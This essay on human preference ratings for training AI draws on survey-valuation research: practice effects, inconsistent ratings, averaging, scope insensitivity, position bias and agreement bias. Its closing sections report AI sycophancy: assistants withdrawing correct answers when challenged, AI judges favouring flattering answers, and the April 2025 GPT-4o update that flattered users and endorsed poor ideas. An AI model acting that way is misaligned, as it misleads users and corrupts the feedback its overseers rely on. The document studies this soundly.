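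## Do many repeated, low-stakes judgments improve the answers?

Respondents to the *Exxon Valdez* survey voted on the escort ships and never had to think about them again. A rater who spends two minutes on each pair of AI answers judges 30 pairs an hour and more than a thousand in a working week. If practice makes people better at choosing, ratings should have an advantage over valuation surveys. But very little depends on any one comparison, so raters may stop thinking hard.

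### The discovered preference hypothesis

In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), the economist Charles Plott proposed that people have consistent preferences but don't know all of them in advance, and discover them by reflecting, choosing and learning from the results. For example, someone who has never eaten celeriac may wrongly expect to dislike it, and one meal can correct the mistake.

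The hypothesis offers a reply to Hausman, who thought that survey respondents often have no stable preference to report. Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, examine what it would mean for contingent valuation. If Plott is right, many of the oddities economists find in stated values are mistakes that should disappear as people gain experience with the decisions. A survey of people making such a decision for the first time would then measure beginners' errors, which raters might stop making over a long series of ratings.

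The best-known evidence comes from markets. *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (List, 2003) studied the endowment effect, people's reluctance to give up something merely because they own it. In two marketplaces, traders with more experience behaved more as standard theory predicts. People without the endowment effect might be more likely to keep trading, so List also ran an experiment and found that experience itself played a significant role. But the traders who showed no significant endowment effect were making six or more trades a month, typically over several years.

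### Learning the task or learning one's tastes

A new rater may learn how the interface works and which errors are serious under the guidelines. After reading many recipes, the rater may also discover that they prefer short ones. Braga and Starmer call learning about rules and procedures "institutional learning" and learning about one's own tastes "value learning".

*Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"* applies a similar distinction to List's result. Traders may be unsure which of two goods they prefer, or unsure about trading itself. The paper conjectures that uncertainty about trading matters more. If so, List's traders mainly got used to trading and may have learned little about their tastes.

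Laboratory work from the 1980s raises the same question. Economists can set an object's value by promising to pay participants a fixed sum for it, and then check whether their bids match that value. They often use a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the highest losing bid. Suppose the object is worth $10 to a participant. Bidding $8 could mean losing it to someone who bid $9, and bidding $12 could mean paying $11. The best bid is $10, but few people see this immediately.

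Cummings and colleagues report that participants needed both a mechanism that rewarded truthful answers and repeated practice with it, and even then only about 70 percent revealed their true values. The researchers concluded that even real cash offers may give misleading values. Richard Bishop and Thomas Heberlein had compared hypothetical answers with the prices at which hunters would actually sell their permits, but the hunters had almost certainly never sold a permit before and had no chance to practise.

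Carson and his colleague Robert Mitchell suggested that people may have needed the practice only because the auction is so unintuitive. They pointed to an experiment in which the amounts people would pay barely changed between trials. Bishop and Heberlein noticed that repetition in that experiment had changed selling prices but apparently not buying prices. If practice had taught people what the good was worth to them, one might expect both prices to change.

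These experiments most clearly show people learning how an auction works. Raters need that kind of learning least, because "Which answer is better?" is an easy question to understand.

### Practice without consequences

Value learning depends on finding out how a choice turned out. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, cite an experiment by van de Kuilen and Wakker on the Allais paradox, a well-known inconsistency in how people choose between gambles. Repeating the choices made people more consistent only when they saw the results of their gambles.

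Delaney and colleagues then tested what happens when people can learn a good's value only by trying it. In an online game, 646 people spent a small budget on imaginary fruits over 10 or 20 rounds. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points, but players began with only a rough guess at it. Buying one unit revealed the value. Instead of fruit, they could always buy bread, which was worth 65 points.

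Players changed their minds mostly in the early rounds and tried fewer new fruits as the game went on. Their choices settled down, but they never discovered the value of some fruits, and they kept losing points as a result. The remaining mistakes were mostly underestimates, because a player who overestimates a fruit will buy it and find out its value. A player who guesses 55 for a fruit worth 75 may stick with bread for the rest of the game.

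The game shows that stable choices are weak evidence of a discovered preference, because people also become consistent when they stop exploring. It assumes that people must try things to learn their value, so it can't show that real tastes work this way.

A rater who prefers one recipe to another doesn't cook either, so they don't find out how the recipes turn out. The feedback raters get usually concerns hidden test questions or the employer's guidelines. A rater who keeps failing the hidden questions will learn which answers the employer counts as correct, and may become faster and more consistent without learning anything about which answers help users. This learning is useful if the guidelines are good, but it differs from the process Plott described.

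For some outputs, however, reading is the whole experience. Someone who compares hundreds of short poems has experienced every one of them, and may well discover that they are tired of rhyming couplets. So repetition should improve judgments of tone and style more than judgments of medical advice.

Training could also preserve pessimistic mistakes like those in the fruit game. If raters wrongly dislike blunt answers at first, the trained model will write fewer of them, and raters will have fewer chances to change their minds. Developers could prevent this by still showing raters some answers in styles that were rejected earlier.

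### What happens over a long series of choices?

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, tested whether people's preferences settled over a series of choices. In one study, 39 students chose a microwave oven from three options, 12 times in a row. The ovens differed in price, capacity and power. Afterwards the students rated each of the six ovens they had seen. Hoeffler and Ariely counted a violation whenever a student had chosen an oven that they later rated below another in the same set.

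Violations fell from 60 percent in the first six choices to 49 percent in the last six. The students also chose faster and became more confident about how much each feature mattered to them. They appeared to be learning what they wanted.

But someone choosing at random from three ovens would produce violations about two thirds of the time, so even the later choices matched the final ratings rather poorly. The last six choices were also closer in time to the ratings, so they would have agreed with the ratings better than the earlier choices even if the students' views had simply drifted during the session.

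Another study in the same paper measured confidence and consistency separately. In it, 84 students earned money by listening to annoying sounds that varied in loudness, length and pay. Some began with 20 easy choices between sounds that differed only in pay, while others began with 20 choices that involved real trade-offs. All then made 45 comparisons between new sounds. Those who had begun with easy choices expressed stronger preferences, but their choices didn't agree significantly better with their final ratings.

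Raters who start with pairs where one answer is obviously broken could become overconfident in the same way. Starting with hard pairs might give them a more realistic idea of the job, but employers would find it harder to tell which raters had answered correctly.

When a survey asks each respondent for several choices, the order of the questions can also affect the answers. Day, Bateman and colleagues (2012), in *Ordering effects and choice set awareness in repeat-response stated preference studies*, ran a large survey on improvements to tap water. People's preferences, and the randomness of their choices, depended on where a question came in the series and what came before it. Showing people all the questions in advance changed these effects but didn't remove them. *Ordering anomalies in choice experiments* finds that such effects can build up over a series, and questions the common practice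 of treating each answer as an independent observation.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If any two errors by the same person have a correlation of ρ, then *n* choices by that person are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 100 choices are worth about nine. A data set can therefore contain many comparisons but much less independent information than its size suggests.

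### Teaching raters a rule

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to change how people judge without changing what they value. Participants learned a simple game in which a delivery vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin, and earns 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short drives.

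There are at least two sensible ways to judge a drive. Partial return counts the points earned so far, while regret measures how much worse the driver's decisions were than the best possible ones. A vehicle that collects coins while heading away from its destination might beat another on partial return but do worse on regret.

The researchers trained ten people to judge by partial return and ten to judge by regret, and gave another ten no special training. Each person compared 50 pairs. With both kinds of training, people's choices fitted the rule they had learned significantly better than the untrained group's choices did. However, the significance tests compare individual choices, and each group's choices came from only ten people.

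All three groups had learned the same point values, so training changed how people expressed a preference, not what was valuable in the game. Training people to follow a rule more closely doesn't always give the developer better data. Reward functions fitted to the choices of people trained on regret produced near-optimal driving more often than those fitted to untrained people's choices, but training on partial return led to comparatively poor driving.

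In a follow-up, participants learned a rule, either partial return or regret, in the delivery game and then judged a different game about a spaceship. The training carried over to the new game for partial return but not for regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because regret is hard to calculate and participants also had to learn a second game. Participants trained on regret reported more trouble staying focused. But the untrained group's judgments were already close to regret, which left less room for improvement.

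These games are very different from comparing chatbot answers, and the two rules usually coincide when a model gives only one response. The experiment is still good evidence that training can move people towards either of two rival conventions. If raters agree more after training, a developer can't conclude that the training brought them closer to a preference they already had.

### How low stakes affect effort

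The economist A. Myrick Freeman argued that survey respondents have little reason to think carefully because they lose nothing by answering inaccurately. Alan Randall replied that they lose a chance to influence policy. That reply is weaker for raters, because each comparison they make hardly affects the model. Raters can lose a bonus for careless work, but only if someone catches it.

A group's low-stakes answers can be good enough for one purpose and bad for another. Cummings and colleagues describe experiments by Vernon Smith in which people stated hypothetical buying and selling prices before trading for real. The stated prices implied a market price that was generally around 95 percent of the actual one, but predictions of how much people would trade were usually poor.

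Bored raters do more harm by taking shortcuts than by clicking at random, because shortcuts can lead many raters to make the same error. Checking whether a cited study exists may take five minutes, while noticing tidy headings takes a second, so raters who skip the check are likely to rely on the same easy clue.

AI tools could have a similar effect. If tired raters ask the same chatbot which answer is better, they will copy the same mistakes. Their ratings will then agree, and an employer who measures quality by agreement may even reward them.

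Developers could look for both kinds of fatigue by showing each pair early in some raters' shifts and late in others'. If tired raters click at random, their choices should move towards an even split. If they take shortcuts, they should pick the longer or tidier answer more often late in the shift.

### When people score the same response again

Rating something a second time is a simple way to test how stable a judgment is. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same policy question, asked months apart, were almost unrelated. He concluded that these people had no real opinion but answered anyway, and called their answers non-attitudes.

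Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, looked for similar behaviour in PRISM, where people scored AI responses from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases in which the same person gave different scores to identical responses from the same model to the same message. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average difference of 35. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

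The researchers sorted the cases by their likely cause:

| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The person had no real preference | 25 | An accurate answer about burying a geocache scored 89 and 15 |
| The person formed a judgment on the spot, using whatever criterion came to mind | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| The person misread the response or misunderstood the task | 4 | A response that merely repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 |
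| The person had a real but unsettled view | 1 | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

These cases can't show how common inconsistency is, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent. They began with 136 pairs of ratings in which one person scored nearly identical messages at least 15 points apart. Requiring identical messages left 135 pairs, also requiring identical responses left 65, and also requiring the same model left 44. The 25 cases in the first row are 57 percent of those 44 large inconsistencies, not of all ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues say they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are.

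The original 136 pairs were about 20 percent of all such pairs in the data. This figure doesn't measure inconsistency either, because many of those pairs involved different responses, which a careful rater might well score differently. If the three scores for the greeting count as three separate pairs, one person's greeting accounts for 3 of the 44 cases.

The causes are also uncertain. The researchers put every inconsistency about a greeting or a thank-you in the first category, but they had used the type of message to help decide the category. PRISM participants often saw several responses side by side, so some may also have used the scale to rank them. They could then give the same greeting 100 when it was the best of one group and 10 when it was the worst of another, without changing their minds. Repeating the same pair of responses would avoid this problem.

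A second data set, PluriHarms, gives a better idea of how common such gaps are, because Ghafouri and colleagues did not select people for inconsistency when they analysed it. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, and three pairs of prompts asked for the same thing in different words. In 71 percent of 281 cases, the two scores were within 15 points of each other, and in 17 percent they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for instructions on overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Three pairs are too few to generalise from, but most people here were reasonably consistent, and a sizeable minority were not.

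People who were more consistent than the median rated prompts 13 points more harmful than the others did, so inconsistency was not just random noise around the same average. Leaving out the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Part of this pattern may come from the scale, since someone who gives almost every prompt a score near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

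Contradictory choices also do not prove that a rater has no preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater who values answer A one point above answer B chooses A 73 percent of the time. If this rater judges the pair twice, the two choices will differ 39 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a rater with no preference.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating about 5 percent of items as a low-effort check, which would mean 50 repeats for a rater who makes 1,000 comparisons. The rater with a modest preference would contradict themselves about 20 times and the rater with none about 25 times, but chance alone typically shifts these counts by three or four. So 50 repeats are too few to assess one rater on close pairs, though the check could work for a large group.

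### What averaging can and can't remove

If raters are inconsistent, developers can collect more ratings and average them so that random errors cancel. Cummings and colleagues illustrate the limits of this method with a joke of Oskar Morgenstern's. Nobody has ever seen the Emperor of China, so his height is estimated by averaging the guesses of all 300 million of his subjects. If the guesses vary randomly by about 30 centimetres, the random error in the average will be less than a fiftieth of a millimetre. But if everyone imagines that emperors are tall, the average will be too high, however precise it is.

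For *n* independent ratings, the typical distance between the average and the truth is

total error = √(shared error² + random error²/*n*)

Suppose the random error in a single rating is 1 and the shared error is 0.2. The middle column below shows the result. The last column shows the result if, with practice, raters become twice as consistent but also learn a convention that raises their shared error to 0.3.

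| Ratings averaged | Total error before practice | Total error after practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 0.58 |
| 25 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 2,500 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

When raters have not practised, averaging 25 ratings removes most of the error. Adding another 2,475 reduces it only from 0.28 to 0.20, and no number of ratings can bring it lower. Practice makes a single rating much more accurate, but once developers average more than 15 ratings, practised raters give a worse result than unpractised ones. An employer who checks ratings one at a time would see that each rating had improved but not that the average had become less accurate.

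These numbers are invented, and real practice might also reduce shared errors, especially if raters learn when they have missed a false claim. But even a shared error of 0.2 can matter. If it favours one of two answers and β is 0.1, the training formula multiplies that answer's odds by *e*², or about seven.

The calculation also assumes that ratings are independent, which they aren't when one person supplies many of them. Suppose each rater has a personal bias of typical size 0.5, in addition to the random and shared errors. With 2,500 ratings from 2,500 people, these biases nearly cancel and the total error is still about 0.20. With 500 ratings from each of five people, it is 0.30. A developer who wants to know what a wide public prefers should therefore recruit more raters before asking the same few for more ratings.

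## What happens to scope insensitivity, order effects and agreement bias?

Averaging can't remove an error that raters share, so developers need to know which shared errors their rating format produces. Scope insensitivity, order effects and agreement bias can occur without money or a public good. A researcher who asked people to rate wetlands out of ten could find all three. Their effect on AI ratings depends on how many answers a rater sees at once, where the answers appear on the screen, and whether the question suggests an answer that the rater can simply accept.

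### What people value when they value birds

*Measuring nonuse damages using contingent valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992, reprinted 2010) reports the bird study that troubled the NOAA panel. On average, respondents said they would pay $80 for nets to save 2,000 birds a year, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000, so a hundredfold increase in birds raised the average by 10 percent.

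Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, suggest that people who hear this question picture a single exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil. The amount they name expresses how they feel about that picture, which is the same whether 2,000 birds die or 200,000. Kahneman and colleagues call this valuation by prototype, and they collect similar results from other surveys:

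| Good | Change in quantity | Change in stated value |
|---|---|---|
| Birds saved from oil ponds | 100 times as many | 10% higher |
| Wilderness areas protected in four western US states | 57 instead of 1 | 28% higher |
| Non-fatal road injuries prevented in the UK | 3 times as many | 29% higher |
| Risk of death from chlorinated drinking water | 600 times as high | 4 times as high |

On this view, a dollar answer expresses an attitude on a dollar scale. To test the idea, Kahneman and Ritov asked 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum about 37 public issues, such as pollution that threatens the peregrine falcon. Each visitor used only one scale: willingness to pay, political support, the importance of the problem, or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. Ranking the issues by average dollar amount gave a similar order to the other scales, with correlations between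 0.76 and 0.84.

The dollar answers were much noisier, however. Differences between the issues accounted for 4 percent of the variation in dollar amounts and 8 to 16 percent on the other scales. Replacing each person's answers with ranks raised these figures to 23 percent for dollars and 26 to 28 percent for the rest. Much of the noise therefore came from people using the dollar scale differently, and the order of their answers was more reliable than the amounts. Pairwise comparisons keep only the order, so they avoid most of this noise.

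But people can neglect quantity even when they aren't answering in dollars. In another study, people read about declines in animal species and either rated the importance of each problem or divided a $40 contribution. On both scales, they added roughly the same amount for a larger decline, whatever the species. Suppose a small decline scores 20 for dolphins and 4 for a snail. If a decline twice as large were twice as bad, the scores would be 40 and 8. People behaved more as if they added 5 to each, giving 25 and 9. A rater might similarly take off one mark for "several mistakes" whether the mistakes concern commas or drug doses.

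### Do surveys pass scope tests?

Carson's defence of surveys relied partly on other studies that had found a response to scope. Kahneman and colleagues dispute one of his best examples, a survey about DDT deposits off Los Angeles in which people would pay almost twice as much for the larger programme. The smaller programme helped two obscure species of fish. The larger one also helped bald eagles and peregrine falcons, so people may have been willing to pay more because they like eagles.

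Carson also gives reasons why stated values needn't rise in proportion to quantity. The thousandth protected lake may be worth less to someone than the first. People may doubt that a government can deliver a very large project. Some would welcome a few more wolves but not many more.

These are good reasons to expect values to rise slowly, but they don't easily explain why people would pay nearly the same for one wilderness area as for 57. Diminishing value could explain this only if the first area satisfied almost all the demand for wilderness, which Kahneman and colleagues find implausible.

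A related failure is the embedding effect, in which the value people give a good depends on whether they consider it alone or as part of something larger. In a 1993 study by Kemp and Maxwell, people asked directly about protection from oil spills off Alaska said they would pay $85. When others first gave an amount for environmental protection in general and then divided it among narrower causes, they allotted 29 cents to protection from Alaskan oil spills. Carson replies that people also break the adding-up rule with ordinary goods, as students did with coffee and pizza in one experiment. The experiment makes the failure look less peculiar to surveys, but it doesn't show which of the two figures a court should use.

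A plain comparison of two AI answers avoids embedding because the rater judges each answer as a whole. The problem could return if developers ask for separate scores for accuracy, tone and completeness and then add them up. A rater who scores tone alone may give it more weight than they would when choosing between whole answers.

### Why quantities are easier to judge together

A figure of 20,000 birds means little to someone who doesn't know whether that is a lot. Hanemann's later version of the bird survey, in which value did rise with scope, used 1 percent and 10 percent of the population, which most people can roughly picture. The two surveys may have reached different results partly because people could judge the numbers in one more easily than in the other.

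Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, developed this idea with second-hand music dictionaries. He asked 116 students to imagine that they were studying music and wanted to spend between $10 and $50 on a dictionary. Some students saw one dictionary and others saw both. Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays, gives the average offers:

| Dictionary | Entries | Condition | Offer when seen alone | Offer when seen together |
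|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | Like new | $24 | $19 |
| B | 20,000 | Torn cover | $20 | $27 |

A torn cover is obviously bad, but few students know how many entries a music dictionary should have. Those who saw only one dictionary therefore judged it mostly by its cover. Those who saw both could tell that B had twice as many entries and offered more for it. Hsee hypothesized that attributes which are hard to judge in isolation count for more when people see the options together.

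He tested it on a choice between two imaginary programmers. One had better university grades, and the other had written 70 programs in a special computer language instead of 10. Students said they understood what the grades meant much better than what the number of programs meant. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports that people who saw only the candidate with better grades offered $32,700, while people who saw only the one with more experience offered $26,800. People who saw both offered $31,200 to the one with better grades and $33,200 to the one with more experience.

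The closest parallel to an AI answer is a set of dishes. Hsee (1998) found that when each person saw only one set, people valued 24 intact pieces more than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. Similarly, a rater who reads only an AI answer with 31 correct facts and two obvious typos may mark it down for the typos. A rater who also reads a shorter answer with 24 of those facts can see that the shorter one leaves out seven.

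This suggests that raters comparing two answers should be more sensitive to differences in quantity than survey respondents who see one quantity alone, provided the raters can detect the difference. For example, if one answer contains two false claims and the other contains six, seeing the answers side by side helps only a rater who can recognise the claims as false.

Even a rater who judges a single answer could judge it better with a point of reference. Hsee and colleagues illustrate this with scores on a business school admission test. If an admissions officer knows only that the average is 500, scores of 590 and 610 both look good. If the average is 600, 610 looks good and 590 looks bad. Developers could give raters a similar reference by telling them how many mistakes a typical answer contains.

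### Do raters mark errors better side by side?

Machine translation provides direct evidence on this, because professional translators mark individual errors in translations. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) had translators work in three formats: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, or only saying which of two translations was better. The same three people judged a given text in all three formats.

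When two translations contain the same error, a rater should mark it in both. Otherwise, one translation looks worse for a fault that both share.

| Measure | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Shared errors marked in both translations, seen separately | 26.8% | 45.1% |
| Shared errors marked in both translations, seen side by side | 67.5% | 78.7% |
| Agreement between raters, translations seen separately | 0.22 | 0.23 |
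| Agreement, side by side with errors marked | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Agreement, side by side with only a preference | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Agreement here runs from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Translators who compared translations side by side also judged the severity of shared errors more consistently. They found more major accuracy errors in the Chinese texts, and a check of 50 passages from one system showed that they had missed many of these when they saw one translation at a time.

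Only part of the improvement came from the side-by-side comparison. The translators marked translations separately in 2023 and side by side in 2024, so they had more experience the second time. Consistency also rose by about 20 points for Chinese and 18 for German between translations they had not seen side by side. If experience and changed habits explain that rise, seeing translations side by side added about another 21 points for Chinese and 16 for German, which is still a large effect.

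The last row of the table is less encouraging for AI ratings, because most raters only choose the better answer, and in this format the translators agreed barely more than when they saw translations separately. Song and colleagues suspect that weighing accuracy against style in one step is harder than marking errors first. Seeing answers side by side helps raters find differences, but they still have to decide how much each one matters. Developers could ask raters to mark errors before they choose, although Song and colleagues estimate that only choosing the better translation costs about a third less than marking errors in single translations.

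How severely raters judge a mistake also depends on what else they can see. In an experiment on image descriptions reported in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), people who could see the image judged wrong colours and wrong types of object more severely than people who had only the text, though the ranking of error types stayed the same. Raters who have the facts may likewise penalise a false statement more heavily than raters who cannot check it.

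### Quantities that look important only in comparison

Comparing two answers can also make people give too much weight to the difference between them. In an experiment in *Distinction Bias* (Hsee and Zhang, 2004), 249 students imagined that they had written a book of poems and were selling it on campus. Some predicted how happy they would be in each of four cases, where 0, 80, 160 or 240 people had bought the book. Others considered only one of these cases.

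Students who compared the outcomes predicted happiness of 3.3 out of 9 for 80 buyers, 6.3 for 160 and 8.5 for 240. Students who saw a single outcome gave average predictions between 7.1 and 7.9 for each of these three sales figures. Comparing the outcomes exaggerated the differences between them, an effect Hsee and Zhang call distinction bias. They expect it when options differ only in degree, not when one is good and the other bad.

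The evidence for this is mixed. Anvari and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of the experiments. According to FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, a page in a catalogue of replications, the result about the poems replicated. The other experiment, in which people copied out lists of pleasant or unpleasant words, did not consistently produce the bias.

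If the bias affects raters, they may prefer an answer with twelve travel tips to one with eight, even though a traveller who received only the eight would have been just as happy. But a patient who is happy with an answer can still be harmed if it omits a warning about a drug. Comparing answers should therefore improve ratings when a difference in quantity has real consequences, and may distort them when it only makes one answer look more impressive.

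Raters can easily count the citations in an AI answer. *Search Arena* (2025) analyses people's choices between answers from AI models that search the web. It finds that users preferred answers with more citations but made little distinction between supporting and irrelevant ones. Citations that supported the claim beside them raised an answer's appeal with a coefficient of 0.29, compared with 0.27 for irrelevant citations. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

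Researchers who judge answers about scientific literature seem to look more closely. *SciArena* (2025) reports that they preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations, and that length influenced them less than it did users of Search Arena (a coefficient of 0.14, against 0.33). Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 of these comparisons, controlling for length and content. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while greater variety in the sources raised it by 1.8 points.

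The researchers had access to the cited sources, which may explain why extra citations didn't impress them. But they also knew the subject and asked different questions from ordinary users, so comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of access. A smaller data set of 169 comparisons by people with doctoral training showed a similar pattern. Those raters also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the list of references.

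### The order of questions and the position of answers

In a valuation survey, the order of the questions can change what they mean. Someone who has already agreed to pay for a cleaner river has less money left for a wetland, and may feel less need for one. Carson therefore expects a good to receive a higher value when it comes first on a list. He compares this with politics, where people care a great deal about who sets the order of the agenda.

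Suppose households would pay $60 for whichever of two similar wetlands comes first and $20 for the other. If researchers randomise the order, the average for each wetland is $40. Neither wetland gains from its position, but households would not pay $40 for either one alone. The average would be different again with ten wetlands on the list. The agency would still have to work out which position matches its actual decision.

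Budgets can't explain every order effect. Kahneman and colleagues asked people in Austin, Texas, about damage to coral reefs and about a form of cancer in the elderly. They told respondents to treat the second problem as the only one they would be asked to help with.

| Problem | Average offer when it came first | Average offer when it came second |
|---|---|---|
| Coral reefs | $45 | $59 |
| Cancer in the elderly | $69 | $109 |

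People offered more for each problem when it came second, whereas a shrinking budget would have led them to offer less. The gap between the offers also grew, from $24 to $50. Kahneman and colleagues think that people first compared each problem with others of its kind, so the cancer seemed a minor health problem and the reefs a major ecological one. In their view, once people saw both problems, the priority they give to human health affected their offers.

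The same change can reverse a choice. When people stated amounts for an ecological problem and a health problem separately, only 41 percent of those who gave different amounts offered more for the health problem. When they had to choose which of the two programmes to keep, 66 percent chose health. Kahneman and colleagues recommend asking for choices, because people then consider more of what matters to them. Pairwise ratings use choices, but the rater still sees only the alternatives the developer selected.

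Position bias in a rating task is simpler. If raters tend to favour the answer on the left, the bias acts like a bonus *d* for that answer:

P(A preferred when A is on the left) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B + *d*)

P(A preferred when A is on the right) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B − *d*)

Suppose that A is truly better by 1 point. The table shows how often raters choose it.

| Bonus for the left-hand answer | A always on the left | A always on the right | Random placement |
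|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% |
| 2 | 95% | 27% | 61% |

If A, the better answer, always appears on the right, a large enough bias makes it lose most comparisons. With random placement, A wins more than half the time however large *d* is, because averaged over both positions, the bias never fully cancels A's advantage on merit. The bias still makes the choices look less decisive, so developers need more comparisons to measure the gap. If they record the positions, they can also estimate *d* and remove it.

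This works because position has nothing to do with an answer's quality. A developer who always put the newer model's answer on the left would credit the new model with the bonus that comes from its position.

Randomising which answer appears on the left does not correct for order effects if position changes how people read. Suppose raters read the left-hand answer carefully and skim the other, so they notice factual mistakes only on the left. If each noticed mistake lowers an answer's score by 1 point, the average penalty under random placement is half a point. Tidy headings still earn full credit on both sides because raters can see them at a glance. Randomising spreads the careless reading equally between the answers, but mistakes still count for too little compared with headings. Developers could check for this by showing the same pairs to two groups of raters, with the positions swapped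 for one group, and comparing how strongly each group penalises known mistakes.

The pairs a rater saw earlier in the shift matter less. If an excellent pair makes the next two answers look dull, it lowers the rater's opinion of both, and the difference between them stays the same. An earlier pair could still make the rater look for different things, such as invented sources. If each rater sees the pairs in a different random order, these effects don't consistently favour one answer, though fatigue late in a shift can affect all raters in the same direction.

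### Saying yes to a price

Agreement bias is easiest to see in a survey that asks people whether they would pay a given price. Suppose every household would pay up to $30 for a programme, but one respondent in ten says yes to any amount. If researchers test prices up to $120, the estimated average is $39, because a tenth of the sample accepts every price between $30 and $120. If they test prices up to $1,000, the estimate is $127. A few people who always agree can therefore affect the average more than everyone else's real opinions.

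Economists can't measure how many respondents are yes-sayers by comparing question formats alone. Kahneman and colleagues note that votes on a stated price imply much higher values than open questions do. Yes-saying would produce that pattern, but so would anchoring on the proposed price, which is their explanation. Carson argues instead that the two formats give people different reasons to overstate or understate their values.

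In a pairwise comparison, raters are asked "Which answer is better?", so a rater who wants to be agreeable has no proposal to say yes to. Agreement bias can still occur when raters are asked whether a single answer is helpful, or when the screen already shows a suggested rating.

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how AI models respond when a user's question contains a false statement, faced this risk. A language model first picked out the lines in which an answer might correct or affirm the statement. The researchers then removed the model's labels and shuffled the lines before people judged them. For some languages, however, raters first saw a lead rater's labels for an English translation and could overrule those labels. When the Hindi and Yoruba raters both disagreed with the English label, that label turned out to be wrong. Raters can therefore reject a suggested answer, but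 these cases don't show how often they accepted a wrong one.

### Answers that agree with the rater

Raters may also prefer an answer because it agrees with them. If *a* is how far an answer agrees and *g* is how much the rater enjoys agreement, the gap they act on is

(*r*_A − *r*_B) + *g*(*a*_A − *a*_B)

Neither random placement nor a larger data set removes the second term. AI researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

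*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, was an early study of the causes of sycophancy. It found sycophancy in five AI assistants of the time, which would, for example, withdraw a correct answer when a user questioned it. In a set of human comparisons used for training, agreement with the user's beliefs was among the features that best predicted which answer raters chose. Both people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistake above one that corrected it. The assistants are long out of date, but the finding about human choices doesn't depend on how capable they were.

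Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether judges prefer flattering answers. The questions expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques, and the flattering answers praised the user and agreed excessively. Human judges chose the flattering answer about half the time, while three commercial AI models acting as judges chose it about 75 to 85 percent of the time. Developers who replace human raters with AI models could therefore make agreement bias worse.

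The two results are compatible. The flattery in the second study was exaggerated and may have looked absurd next to an ordinary answer. The judges were also reading praise meant for someone else. A hired rater who doesn't care about modern art gains nothing from praise of a stranger's taste in it, but the person who asked the question might enjoy the praise. Agreement bias should therefore be stronger when users rate answers to their own questions than when hired raters judge other people's conversations. A developer could test this by showing the same pairs of answers to both groups.

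Survey respondents can be too agreeable, but the wetland they are valuing doesn't adapt to their answers. When an AI model is trained on human ratings, the training can turn raters' modest liking for agreement into a strong habit of agreeing in the model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed poor ideas and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

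In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that it had combined several changes that had each looked promising, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The update had done well in automated tests and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead.

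A thumbs-up resembles a one-item survey more than a pairwise comparison. The user normally sees only one answer, so Hsee's hypothesis suggests that warmth will count for more than completeness, because completeness is harder to judge without a second answer. The user also asked the question and may have an opinion to defend. These features could explain why the ratings favored agreement, but OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separated their effect from that of the other changes.

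Tests of reward models by Shapira and colleagues show that sycophancy remained a problem in 2026. *Pushback in a Haystack* found that phrases clearly correcting or affirming a user's false statement made up only a small proportion of the lines in each model's answer, and it describes the responses as ambiguous and ineffective. A model can thus avoid outright agreement and still leave the user's mistake uncorrected.

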